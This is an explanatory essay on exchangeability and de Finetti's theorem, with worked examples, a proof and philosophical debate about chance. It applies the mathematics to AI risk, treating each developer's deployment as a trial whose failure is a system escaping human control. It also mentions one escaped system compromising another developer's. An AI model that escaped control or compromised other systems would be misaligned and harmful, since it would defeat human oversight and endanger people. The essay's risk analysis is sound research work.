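# Exchangeability, de Finetti's theorem and risks that share one unknown

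## Trials that are exchangeable but not independent

A sequence of events is exchangeable if the probability of any pattern of outcomes stays the same when the events are reordered. In three tosses of the same coin, for example, heads, tails, tails is as probable as tails, tails, heads, whatever the coin's bias. The logician William Ernest Johnson introduced the concept in 1924. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti then built much of his theory of probability on it, including the theorem named after him.

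Exchangeability is useful when several attempts at the same thing look alike but are not independent, because one unknown fact affects them all. Suppose a contractor builds ten bridges from a new kind of steel. If the steel turns brittle in frost, all ten are in danger; otherwise, hardly any are. An engineer may have no idea which bridge is weakest and still know that the ten will tend to survive or fail together. The companies now building advanced artificial intelligence may be in a similar position, since nobody knows how hard it is to make such systems safe. An estimate of the risk from AI can change severalfold depending on whether it treats the companies' attempts as independent.

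### Probability as a degree of belief

The probabilities in this subject are mostly credences, meaning a person's degrees of belief, rather than chances that exist in the world. For example, once a tossed coin has landed and been covered, the outcome is settled, but someone who has not looked can still reasonably give heads a probability of one half.

De Finetti defined a person's credence in an event as the price at which that person would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Interpretations of Probability*). Someone who knows that exactly one of two hypotheses is true, and who pays 0.80 for a bet on the first and 0.30 for a bet on the second, has spent 1.10 on bets that will return exactly 1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and a person whose credences obey the ordinary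 rules of probability is safe from one.

The betting definition of credence has known problems. A person may refuse to bet, or may have one price for buying and another for selling. Some bets on catastrophe could never be collected. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The usual fix is to define a credence as the price a person regards as fair, whether or not any bet takes place, and this is the definition that matters for such disasters.

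### Coins, urns and mixtures

A trial is one attempt, recorded as 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. For a coin, heads can count as failure. Two trials are independent when learning the outcome of one does not change the probability that the other fails. If a coin is known to be fair, the second toss has a probability of ½ of landing heads whatever the first toss did, so the probability of two heads is ½ × ½ = ¼. Multiplying probabilities this way is valid only for independent trials.

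Suppose a drawer holds two coins, one that lands heads 75% of the time and one that lands heads 25% of the time. Someone picks a coin blindly and tosses it twice. *Exchangeable Random Sequences* (2012) uses this pair of coins to show that tosses can be dependent even when neither affects the other. If the person knew which coin it was, the tosses would be independent. Statisticians call such trials conditionally independent, meaning independent once some further fact is known. If the person doesn't know which coin it is, the probability of heads on any one toss is one half, but the probability of two heads is ½ × 0.75² + ½ × 0.25² = 0.3125. This is more than the 0.25 that independence would give, because a first head is evidence that the coin is the one that favours heads.

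The calculation above is a mixture, a weighted average of several probability models. Here the models are the two coins, and each has weight one half. The set of weights is called the mixing distribution.

Exchangeability asks for something different from independence. For any finite list of trials X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ, the formal definition in Imperial College London's *The De Finetti 0-1 Representation Theorem* requires that

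P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = P(X_π(1), X_π(2), …, X_π(n))

for every reordering π of the positions. The tosses from the drawer pass this test, since heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads each have probability 0.1875. So does an urn that holds one red marble and two blue ones, if someone draws all three without putting any back. The red marble is equally likely to come first, second or third, so each of the three possible orders has probability one third. These draws are plainly not independent, because once the red marble is out, no later draw can be red.

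Trials can also be independent but not exchangeable. If we toss the 75% coin first and the 25% coin second, knowing which is which, the tosses are independent. They are not exchangeable, because heads-then-tails has probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 and tails-then-heads only 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625.

Exchangeability is therefore a judgement about what a person knows. To call trials exchangeable is to have no information that would make one arrangement of the outcomes more credible than another, which is weaker than believing the trials to be identical. De Finetti's theorem, in the summary that Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, gives, is that exchangeable beliefs about an infinite sequence of yes-or-no trials always amount to a mixture of independent coin-tossing experiments. (The urn is no counterexample, because it runs out of marbles.)

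### Two trials in an easy or a hard world

The drawer of coins becomes a model of risk with a change of numbers. Suppose the world is one of two kinds. In an easy world each trial fails with probability 5%, and in a hard world each trial fails with probability 80%. Within either world the trials are independent. Nobody knows which world is the actual one, and a person who has weighed the evidence has credence 0.8 in the easy world and 0.2 in the hard one. That person's probability that a single trial fails is

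0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20.

The same averaging gives the probability of each of the four possible results of two trials. Both trials fail with probability 0.05² = 0.0025 in the easy world and 0.80² = 0.64 in the hard world, so the person's overall probability that both fail is 0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.002 + 0.128 = 0.13. The last column of the table gives the probabilities for two independent trials that each fail 20% of the time.

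| Result | Easy world | Hard world | Mixture (0.8 easy, 0.2 hard) | Independent trials at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 0.0025 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| First only fails | 0.0475 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Second only fails | 0.0475 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Neither fails | 0.9025 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Swapping the two trials exchanges the middle rows of the mixture, which are both 0.07, and leaves the other rows unchanged, so the trials are exchangeable. The same holds for more trials. Among three trials, a failure followed by two successes has probability 0.8 × (0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95) + 0.2 × (0.80 × 0.20 × 0.20) = 0.0425. Moving the failure to second or third place only reorders the factors inside each bracket.

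But the trials are not independent. If they were, both would fail with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The actual probability is 0.13, more than three times as high. Someone who learns that the first trial failed should therefore raise the probability that the second fails from 0.20 to 0.13 / 0.20 = 0.65.

The trials are dependent even though neither influences the other, and they could take place on different continents. Someone who knew that the world was easy would assign a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 to both trials failing, and would learn nothing about the second trial from the first. The dependence exists only for people who do not know which world they are in. Since nobody knows, it matters to anyone making a decision.

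Both right-hand columns give each trial a 20% chance of failure, so an analyst cannot choose between them by estimating the risk of one trial more carefully. Two people can agree on the 20% and still disagree widely about the probability of a double failure. It is 0.04 for someone who is sure that every trial fails at a rate of exactly 20%, and 0.20 for someone who thinks that failure is either certain (credence 0.2) or impossible (credence 0.8). The running example falls between the two.

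### Epistemic and aleatory uncertainty

Engineers call the two layers in the example aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty (from the Latin for dice) remains even when the right model is known, while epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, describe aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure under study and epistemic uncertainty as belonging to the observer. They take a structure whose strength averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, under a load that averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. If both quantities follow the bell curve, the load exceeds the strength with probability 0.0027, and all of that uncertainty is aleatory. In practice an engineer estimates those averages and spreads from limited data, so the failure probability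 is itself uncertain. One of the models they recommend has an outer layer for the observer's uncertainty and an inner layer for the variability of the structure.

In the running example, the outer layer, the credences of 0.8 and 0.2, is epistemic. The inner layer, the rates of 5% and 80%, is aleatory, because even someone who knew that the world was hard could not say which trials would be among the 20% that succeed. The overall figure of 20% per trial blends the two layers, and Li and colleagues warn that blending can bias an analysis. Blending does no harm for a single trial, but for two trials it loses the information needed to get 0.13 rather than 0.04. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, made the same point for engineering, that epistemic uncertainty can make events dependent and that an analyst who doesn't model it as epistemic may miss the dependence.

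Both parts of the uncertainty can be measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. A trial with a 20% chance of failure has 0.72 bits. Someone who knew which world they were in would still face 0.29 bits in the easy world and 0.72 in the hard one, an average of 0.37 when weighted by the credences. The remaining 0.35 bits, about half of the total, are epistemic, because they come from not knowing which world is the actual one.

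The line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the arithmetic makes it look. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats it as the analyst's choice, since what counts as aleatory at one level of detail can become epistemic at a finer one. The 5% failure rate in the easy world, for example, might be due to faulty parts that a patient inspector could find. For the table, it matters whether the trials share the unknown. An undetected faulty part in one trial's equipment gives no information about the other trial, so the two still behave like separate rolls of a die. A flaw in a component that every trial uses belongs in the outer layer, with the easy and hard worlds.

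More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, although a common definition describes it as the kind that more data would remove. Young (2026) gives a counterexample in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Observations at one location are fair coin flips independent of the bit, while a single observation at a second location reveals it. A researcher who collects data only at the first location never learns anything about the bit, though the uncertainty is entirely epistemic. Outcomes are informative about which world we are in only if their probabilities differ between the worlds. Trials that fail at 5% in one world and 80% in the other easily meet this condition, but the difference is an assumption of the example and has to be argued for in any application.

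### Why AI developers may share an unknown

For AI, let a trial be one developer's deployment of a very capable system, and let failure mean that the system escapes human control with catastrophic results. The easy and hard worlds then differ in how difficult it is to make such systems safe. The numbers in the example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and nobody has measured the real values.

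People who work on AI safety treat the difficulty of the problem as a fact about the world that they have yet to discover. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) placed it anywhere from very easy to impossible. In the optimistic case, existing techniques would be largely sufficient; in the middle case, catastrophe was plausible but a large scientific effort could avert it; in the pessimistic case, the problem was essentially unsolvable. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale for the difficulty of alignment, the task of getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards. The scale runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (a famous open problem in computer science), to impossible.

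Informed people disagree about where alignment falls on that scale. Olah's colleague Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, but that the evidence so far does little to rule out a problem on the scale of Apollo. He adds that developers could fail even if the problem is only as hard as steam-engine safety, which is why the easy world in the example has a failure rate above zero. *Alignment is not solved*, a more hopeful essay from January 2026, finds that the problem increasingly looks solvable. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, from the same year, rates it harder than steam-engine safety and probably easier than Apollo, and attributes much of the spread in experts' estimates of AI risk to disagreement about this difficulty. An optimist and a pessimist can therefore agree about each particular company and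 still disagree about how likely each world is.

If the difficulty of alignment is a single fact, the same answer applies to every developer. The technical situation that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) gives some reason to think so. He writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He counts two main classes of alignment training in practical use. One rewards a model for behaving consistently with a written specification, and can break down in situations that training did not cover. The other draws on well-behaved patterns in the text the model first learned from, and can give way when developers train the model hard on difficult objectives. He also says there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalize to new situations. He does not say that developers' failures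 would be correlated, but this follows fairly directly, because companies that rely on the same few methods, without a theory of when those methods work, would be exposed to the same unexpected failures.

It is harder to say how much we can learn about the surprise from today's deployments. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If so, good behaviour from present systems is like the coin flips at Young's first location, and a long record of it would barely shift the weights between the easy and the hard world.

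Developers also differ in money, caution and skill, and an analyst who knows of such differences cannot treat them as exchangeable. Their risks still depend on the same unknown difficulty. Suppose a careful developer fails 4% of the time in the easy world and 70% in the hard one, and a careless developer 6% and 90%. Swapping them changes the probabilities, so they are not exchangeable. The probability that both fail is 0.8 × 0.04 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.70 × 0.90, or about 0.128, whereas multiplying their separate risks of 17.2% and 22.8% would give 0.039.

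## De Finetti's theorem and its proof

In the running example, we assumed two worlds and derived the exchangeability of the trials from them. De Finetti's theorem starts from exchangeability instead. Suppose a person thinks that the probability of a sequence of outcomes doesn't depend on their order, however long the sequence, and has assumed nothing about worlds or failure rates. De Finetti proved that this person's probabilities are exactly those of someone who believes that all the trials share one unknown failure rate, and that only one set of weights on the possible rates fits those probabilities.

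### The statement

Let X₁, X₂, X₃, … be an infinite sequence of trials, each equal to 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not, and suppose that every finite stretch of the sequence is exchangeable. Then there is exactly one probability distribution F on the interval from 0 to 1 such that

P(X₁ = x₁, …, X_m = x_m) = ∫₀¹ θ^s (1 − θ)^(m−s) dF(θ)

for every number of trials m and every pattern x₁, …, x_m of zeros and ones, where s is the number of ones in the pattern. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes*, give the theorem in this form.

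The left side is the person's probability for one particular pattern, such as failure, success, failure. On the right, θ (theta) stands for a possible failure rate. If the rate were known to be θ and the trials were independent, a pattern with s failures and m − s successes would have probability θ^s (1 − θ)^(m−s), with one factor for each trial. F is the mixing distribution, and F(θ) is the probability that the rate is θ or lower. The integral sign and dF(θ) together mean "average over all possible rates, weighted by F".

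When F puts its weight on a few separate rates, the integral is an ordinary sum, as Faragó (2021), in *de Finetti Style Theorems With Applications to Network Analysis*, points out. In the running example F has weight 0.8 at 5% and 0.2 at 80%, so a pattern with s failures in m trials has probability

0.8 × 0.05^s × 0.95^(m−s) + 0.2 × 0.80^s × 0.20^(m−s).

F can also spread its weight over a continuous range of rates. If someone finds every rate between 0 and 1 equally credible, the integral equals s!(m−s)!/(m+1)!, where s! means 1 × 2 × … × s and 0! is 1. That person's probability that two trials both fail is 2!0!/3!, or one third.

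One direction of the theorem is easy, because any mixture of independent trials, such as the running example, is exchangeable. The converse is more surprising, because it derives a failure rate with a probability distribution from only the judgement that reordering the trials doesn't change their joint probability.

Faragó illustrates this with George Pólya's urn scheme. In its smallest version, an urn holds one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats this for ever. Red counts as failure. The urn has no fixed failure rate, since the chance of red changes after every draw. But red-then-white and white-then-red both have probability ½ × ⅓. For a longer sequence, the denominators are 2, 3, 4 and so on, whatever the colours. The numerators for the red draws are 1, 2, 3, …, wherever those draws fall, and the same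 is true of the white draws. So any sequence of m draws with s reds has probability s!(m−s)!/(m+1)!.

This is the same formula as before, so the urn produces colours with exactly the probabilities they would have if someone had first picked a failure rate uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and then tossed a coin with that rate for ever.

### The rate as a long-run frequency

The rate θ is the limit of the fraction of failures among the first N trials as N grows, as defined in Imperial College London's statement of the theorem. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023) explain in *De Finetti's theorem and related results for infinite weighted exchangeable sequences* that the trials are independent once θ is fixed, so by the law of large numbers the fraction of failures converges to θ. Someone who saw the entire sequence would therefore know θ, and F describes what a person believes about θ before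 seeing any trials.

In the running example, the observed failure fraction will settle at 5% or 80%. *Hoeffding-Type Concentration Bounds for Exchangeable Random Variables* (Gottschling and Caprio, 2026) shows that after M trials, the probability that the observed fraction is t or more away from every possible rate is at most 2e^(−2Mt²). With M = 100 and t = 0.15, this is about 0.02, so there is at least a 97% chance that the failure fraction is either below 20% or between 65% and 95%. The average over the two worlds is about 20%, but a forecast that about 20% of the trials will fail is wrong in both.

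De Finetti noticed that proving the fraction settles somewhere with probability 1 requires the axiom of countable additivity, which says that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happens equals the sum of their probabilities. He did not accept this axiom as a rule for credences. Cifarelli and Regazzini, in a survey of his work, reproduce his example of what can go wrong without it. The example uses fractions with a finite binary expansion, such as 5/8, whose digits are 1, 0, 1 and then zeros for ever. Suppose we pick one at random from all those with at most n digits, and let n grow. In the limit, any finite number of digits behave like independent tosses of a fair coin. Yet each of these fractions has only zeros after some point, so its long-run proportion of ones is 0 instead of one half. Without countable additivity, we can still prove the weaker result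 that the probability distribution of the failure fraction converges to F. The integral formula needs nothing more, and most statisticians accept the axiom anyway.

### The proof

Polson and Zantedeschi reproduce a short proof by David Heath and William Sudderth that uses little more than an urn model. It starts with a pattern of m trials, s of them failures, and a much longer run of N trials that begins with those m.

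Suppose we know only that j of the N trials failed. By exchangeability, every order of j failures and N − j successes is equally probable, so the trials are like drawing all the marbles, one by one without replacement, from an urn of j red marbles and N − j white ones. The first m trials are the first m draws. Given j, the probability of the pattern is a product of fractions such as j/N × (j−1)/(N−1) × …, where each fraction is the number of marbles left of the required colour divided by the total number left.

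Since j is not known in advance, we get the person's probability of the pattern by averaging these urn probabilities over j, weighting each by the probability that exactly j of the N trials fail. This average is exact for every N from m upwards. It is also the same for every N, because the person's probability of the pattern in the first m trials does not depend on how many later trials we consider.

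The result so far is a mixture of urns. To turn the urns into coins, we number the marbles from 1 to N and draw m of them with replacement, returning each marble before the next draw. Any two draws pick the same marble with probability 1/N, and there are m(m−1)/2 pairs of draws, so the chance of any repeat is at most m(m−1)/(2N). When no marble repeats, the draws have the same distribution as draws without replacement. The probability of any pattern therefore differs between the two methods by at most m(m−1)/(2N), which is 0.00001 for the first five trials out of a million. With replacement, each draw is red with probability θ = j/N regardless of the others, so a pattern with s reds has probability θ^s (1 − θ)^(m−s).

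Let F_N be the probability distribution of the failure fraction j/N. The probability of the pattern equals the average of θ^s (1 − θ)^(m−s) under F_N, with an error of at most m(m−1)/(2N). The error goes to zero as N grows, and the probability of the pattern does not depend on N. Since the failure fractions all lie between 0 and 1, no probability can be lost in the limit, and a standard result, Helly's selection theorem, gives an increasing sequence of values of N along which F_N converges to a distribution F. Because θ^s (1 − θ)^(m−s) is continuous, its average under F_N converges to its average under F, so the formula holds exactly for F.

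The argument needs an infinite sequence only where N grows without limit. If there could be at most ten trials, the error would remain, and for some finite exchangeable sequences no mixture of coins fits.

### Four trials in numbers

In the running example, let N = 4 and m = 2, and let the pattern be two failures. The person assigns this pattern probability 0.13, and the proof should recover that number from the totals alone.

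| Failures in four trials | Probability | First two both fail, drawing without replacement | First two both fail, drawing with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6519 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1423 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.0416 | 0.1667 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.0823 | 0.5 | 0.5625 |
| 4 | 0.0819 | 1 | 1 |

The third column depends only on exchangeability. Two failures among four trials can occur in six equally probable orders, and only one begins with both failures, which gives 1/6. Weighting the third column by the second gives 0.13, the correct value. Weighting the last column gives 0.1475, which is too high by 0.0175. The bound of m(m−1)/(2N) is 0.25 here, far larger than the actual error.

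The excess comes from drawing the same trial twice. Two draws with replacement from four trials have 16 equally likely outcomes. In 12 of them the draws pick different trials, which both fail with probability 0.13. In the other 4 they pick the same trial, which fails with probability 0.20. The average is (12 × 0.13 + 4 × 0.20)/16 = 0.1475. With ten trials the average falls to 0.137, with a hundred to 0.1307 and with a thousand to 0.13007.

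As the number of trials grows, the distribution of the failure fraction approaches the mixing distribution. With four trials the fraction can only be 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1, and its distribution, in the second column of the table, looks little like weights of 0.8 and 0.2. With a hundred trials, almost 0.8 of the probability lies close to a failure fraction of 5% and almost 0.2 close to 80%. The chance of a fraction between 20% and 60% is then below one in 10,000.

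### Why only one distribution fits

In principle, different choices of ever larger N might have led to different limits F. To rule this out, apply the formula to a run of k failures with no successes. It becomes

P(the first k trials all fail) = ∫₀¹ θ^k dF(θ).

The right side is the k-th moment of F, which is the average of θ^k. A distribution on a bounded interval is determined by its moments, and here the moments are probabilities the person already holds, so F is unique.

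Kirsch (2018), in *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem*, bases the whole proof on moments and uses no urns. He multiplies out the k-th power of the failure fraction among N trials, which gives N^k terms, one for each list of k trials. At most (k−1)^k × N^(k−1) of the lists name some trial twice. As N grows, their share becomes negligible, and every other list contributes the probability that k different trials all fail. The k-th moment of the failure fraction therefore converges to that probability. The count of 16 pairs above, 4 of them repeats, is his argument with k = 2 and N = 4.

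In the running example the probabilities that the first one, two, three and four trials all fail are 0.20, 0.13, 0.1025 and 0.0819. Anyone who agrees with the whole infinite list must put weight 0.8 on a failure rate of 5% and 0.2 on a rate of 80%. Agreeing on the start of the list is not enough. Suppose a second person has credence 9/13 (about 0.69) that failure is impossible and 4/13 that it happens at a rate of 65%. They also give 0.20 for one failure and 0.13 for two, but only 0.0845 for three.

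A person therefore cannot change the mixing distribution without changing their probabilities for outcomes. Bayesian statisticians, who treat unknown quantities as having probability distributions, call the mixing distribution a prior. According to *More Uses of Exchangeability* (2009), the theorem shows that a prior over an unknown distribution is logically equivalent to the assumption that the data are exchangeable.

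### From Bologna to Hewitt and Savage

The French mathematician Jules Haag was, like Johnson, a forerunner of de Finetti. According to Cifarelli and Regazzini, Haag described exchangeable events at a congress in Toronto in 1924 and gave an incomplete proof of the theorem. De Finetti came to the idea independently of Haag and presented his version, with a rigorous derivation, at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Bologna in September 1928, when he was 22. He wanted to explain why someone who regards probability as a degree of belief may still use past frequencies to predict future ones.

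De Finetti called exchangeable events "equivalent", and the word "exchangeable" came later, from either Pólya or Maurice Fréchet. Authors date the theorem variously to 1929, 1930 or 1931 because de Finetti published it more than once, and his full Bologna paper did not appear until 1932. His original proof used Fourier analysis. The urn argument comes from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin, who published it in 1932, and de Finetti adopted it in his long 1937 essay, *La prévision*.

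That essay also extends the theorem from yes-or-no events to quantities that can take any real value. Eugene Dynkin proved the same extension independently in 1953. Hewitt and Savage (1955), in *Symmetric measures on Cartesian products*, extended the theorem to outcomes of almost any kind, which is why many authors call the general result the de Finetti–Hewitt–Savage theorem.

In the general version the shared unknown is a whole probability distribution. Suppose an analyst records how many people each accident injures, instead of just whether an accident happened. If the accidents are exchangeable, the analyst's beliefs are a mixture of models in which the accidents are independent and all follow one distribution of injuries, which nobody knows. Write P for a candidate distribution, and P(A₁) for the probability it gives to an outcome in the set A₁, say "more than ten injuries". The theorem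 then reads

P(X₁ in A₁, …, X_m in A_m) = ∫ P(A₁) × … × P(A_m) dμ(P),

where the P on the left is the analyst's own probability and μ is the mixing distribution, which now spreads weight over all the candidates. With yes-or-no trials each candidate P amounts to a single number θ, and this reduces to the earlier formula.

The extension fails for some spaces of outcomes. In 1979, Lester Dubins and David Freedman used a space with gaps in it to construct an exchangeable sequence that is not a mixture of independent ones. Barber and colleagues state the theorem for spaces without such gaps, which include ordinary numbers and lists of numbers. Faragó thinks this restriction is highly unlikely to matter in any application.

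A more practical difficulty is that most people find it hard to put meaningful numbers on a prior over all possible distributions, as Persi Diaconis observed in 1988 (quoted by Cifarelli and Regazzini). A lot of later work therefore looks for symmetries stronger than exchangeability, which narrow the candidates to a familiar family such as the bell curves. For yes-or-no trials, by contrast, only one number is uncertain.

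### Independent sequences as corners

The theorem also has a geometric form, and *Generalizing the de Finetti--Hewitt--Savage theorem* (2020) credits Hewitt and Savage with using it to reach their more general result. In this form, each possible set of exchangeable beliefs about an endless sequence is a point. Any weighted average of two exchangeable sets of beliefs is also exchangeable, so the straight line between any two points stays inside the collection. A shape with this property is called convex. An extreme point of a convex shape is one that is not an average of two other points in it, like the corner of a triangle.

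The extreme points of the set of exchangeable beliefs are the independent sequences with a known failure rate θ, one for each θ from 0 to 1. The running example lies on the line between the extreme points for 5% and 80%, one fifth of the way from the first to the second.

To see why independence with a known rate sits at a corner, suppose that certainty of a 20% rate were an average of two other sets of exchangeable beliefs. By the theorem, each of the two is a mixture of rates, so their average is too. Only one mixing distribution fits that average, and it puts all its weight on 20%. Both ingredients must then put all their weight on 20%, which makes them the same as the original beliefs. Conversely, beliefs that allow for more than one rate are not at a corner, because they can always be split, for example into the part with rates below some value and the part with rates above it.

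The uniqueness of the mixture can also be understood geometrically. Every point in a triangle is a weighted average of the corners in exactly one way, which is not true of a square, because its centre is the midpoint of both diagonals. The set of exchangeable beliefs is like a triangle in this respect, but it has infinitely many corners.

Hewitt and Savage proved a companion result about the corners, their zero-one law. It applies to any event that stays the same when someone reorders a finite number of trials, such as "more than half of the trials fail in the long run". For independent trials with a known rate, every such event has probability 0 or 1. In the running example, this event has probability 0.2, which is the credence in the hard world. So a person who is unsure about such an event is unsure only about which corner describes the actual sequence, which is the outer, epistemic layer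 of uncertainty.

### What exchangeability leaves open

Exchangeability guarantees that a mixing distribution F exists but does not restrict which one it is. *The infinite extendibility problem for exchangeable real-valued random vectors* (2019) attributes to de Finetti the result that exchangeable beliefs about infinite yes-or-no sequences correspond one to one with the probability distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. F can therefore be any distribution on that interval, including one with all its weight on a single rate, in which case the trials are independent. So arguing that AI developers' attempts are exchangeable does not give a reason to think that they will fail together. That reason has to come from evidence that the common rate is uncertain, and how strongly the attempts tend to fail together depends on how widely F is spread.

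The theorem also does not identify a cause. The trials in the easy and hard worlds do not affect each other, whereas each draw from the Pólya urn physically changes the odds of the next. Yet the sequence of colours drawn from the urn has the same probabilities as tosses of a coin whose unknown chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so no record of outcomes, however long, could distinguish the urn from the coin.

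The urn and the coin behave differently when someone intervenes. Suppose an inspector forces the first trial to succeed. With the urn, that means adding a white ball, and the chance of red on the next draw falls from one half to one third. With the coin, the inspector places it by hand with the success side up. This gives no information about the coin's rate, so the chance that the next toss fails is still one half. For AI, the urn would correspond to failures that spread, for example if one developer's escaped system compromised another developer's. The coin would correspond to a common difficulty that every developer faces separately. Preventing the first failure would make the second developer safer only if failures spread.

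## What the shared unknown is

A person with exchangeable beliefs about an infinite sequence of trials reasons as if they all shared an unknown failure rate θ. People who accept de Finetti's theorem still disagree about what θ is. Some take it to be a real property of the world, others a convenient way of writing down beliefs about outcomes. The arithmetic is the same on both views, but they lead to different answers about what research could reveal about θ today and whether θ would stay the same if developers changed their methods.

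### θ as a way of writing down beliefs

De Finetti is famous for the remark "Probability does not exist." He meant that a probability reflects what a person expects and is not a property of the coin or the machine. Poirier calls this approach instrumentalist. People use past observations to predict future ones, and θ is a mathematical fiction, neither true nor false, that helps them do so. A person's actual beliefs are a list of probabilities for observable outcomes, such as the 0.20, 0.13 and 0.1025 that the first one, two and three trials all fail. Credences of 0.8 in a failure rate of 5% and 0.2 in a failure rate of 80% summarize that endless list in four numbers.

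Berkovitz explains in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* that de Finetti therefore rejected the idea that a subjective probability is a guess about an objective one. De Finetti also gave probabilities only to events that someone could verify. By that standard, "the next ten trials all succeed" can have a probability, but "the long-run rate is exactly 5%" cannot, because nobody can finish observing an endless sequence.

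Critics object that such a theory allows almost any opinion, because someone who is 99.9% sure of a catastrophe on the strength of a dream can still avoid every Dutch book. Berkovitz thinks this misreads de Finetti, who expected people to reach their probabilities by reasoning rigorously from all the available information, even though judgement always enters. That reply deals with the dreamer, but it doesn't settle a disagreement between two careful people who reach different mixing distributions from the same evidence, since on de Finetti's view there is no true distribution for either to have missed.

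### θ as an objective chance

A believer in objective chance starts with a real tendency to fail that all the trials share. Its strength, θ, is unknown, but the trials are independent once θ is fixed. Uncertainty about θ makes the believer's probabilities a mixture of independent trials, and therefore exchangeable. De Finetti instead starts with exchangeability and derives θ from it.

Some probabilities look objective. *The subjective theory*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a uranium isotope, whose probability of disintegrating within a year seems as much a physical fact as its mass. Frank Ramsey, who invented the subjective theory independently of de Finetti, was willing to accept a second kind of probability for such cases. De Finetti rejected a second kind and used exchangeability to explain these probabilities as credences. Lewis sided with Ramsey in *A Subjectivist's Guide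 to Objective Chance*, writing that a subjectivist "need not make war" on other conceptions of probability.

Anyone who believes in chances has to explain why outcomes are evidence about them. The usual rule multiplies the credence in each possible rate by θ^s (1 − θ)^(m−s), the probability of the observed pattern at that rate, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This rule assumes that someone who knows the chance of failure is θ should have credence θ in failure. In *De Finetti's Gambit*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2025) asks what could justify this assumption if chances are a basic feature of the world. He imagines God creating a world of coin tosses by turning a dial to set the chance of heads and then choosing how each toss lands. Every sequence of outcomes is compatible with every dial setting except 0 and 1, so it is mysterious why seeing heads on half the tosses should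 tell us anything about the dial. Defining the chance as the actual frequency doesn't solve the problem, because then a coin tossed an odd number of times could not be fair.

For de Finetti the rule needs no further explanation, because it follows from the symmetry of the person's own beliefs. But on a strict version of his view, it is not true that radium-227 has a half-life of about 42 minutes, as physicists say it does. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a milder version, which he called a pragmatic reduction of chance. On this version we may talk of credences about chance, but having them is just having exchangeable credences about outcomes, and the mixing distribution represents the credences about chance.

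Schwarz builds on Skyrms's version by giving a person credences about pairs, each consisting of a sequence of outcomes and a chance. In this framework, "if our beliefs were different, the chances would be different" is false, as it should be. A remaining worry is that a scientist with a peculiar prior could infer a half-life of 42 years from the same data. Schwarz suggests calling such priors irrational, which adds an objective standard that de Finetti seems not to have wanted.

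Other writers have stressed that a scientist loses little by dropping chance. Richard Jeffrey's *Subjective Probability* (2004) treats exchangeability as a definite initial state of mind that a person updates on statistical data. Jeffrey saw some truth in frequentism (the view that probabilities are frequencies), since statistics are one of the main things that determine what people believe. Persi Diaconis and Skyrms go further in *Ten Great Ideas about Chance*, calling it a "philosophically sensational result" that a symmetry in beliefs can replace both chance and the prior over chances. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a psychologist who quotes them on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, was unmoved because he had always regarded probability as a degree of reasonable belief and had no worry that the theorem could resolve.

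Philip Dawid's *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* (2004) gives a reason to care that should appeal to both camps. Most people who model coin tosses assume independence at a fixed rate. De Finetti asked when that model is reasonable and found that it follows from one particular symmetry. Frequencies matter in the special cases where that symmetry holds, and other symmetries lead to other models. An analyst who has assumed that AI developers fail independently at a 20% rate can likewise ask whether a failure at one company would leave her forecast for the next unchanged.

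### Must rational beliefs be exchangeable?

All of this assumes that the person's beliefs are exchangeable. In the blog post *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, Schwarz doubts that a rational person's beliefs would be. If twenty tosses alternated between heads and tails, starting with heads, he would expect heads next. If they landed ten heads and ten tails in no obvious order, he would give heads a 50% chance on the next toss. Exchangeability requires him to give the two sequences the same probability and to make the same prediction after each, which he thinks would be irrational.

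The objection applies even if a person only slightly suspects a pattern. Suppose they assign a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that the tosses alternate for ever, starting with heads, and otherwise find every rate of heads equally credible. Under the equally credible rates, any particular sequence of ten heads and ten tails has a probability of about one in 3.9 million. Under the alternating hypothesis, the alternating sequence is certain. After twenty alternating tosses, the person's credence in that hypothesis has risen to about 80%, and the probability that the next toss is heads is about 90%. Someone without the suspicion would still put that probability at 50% after a thousand alternating tosses, which is hard to defend.

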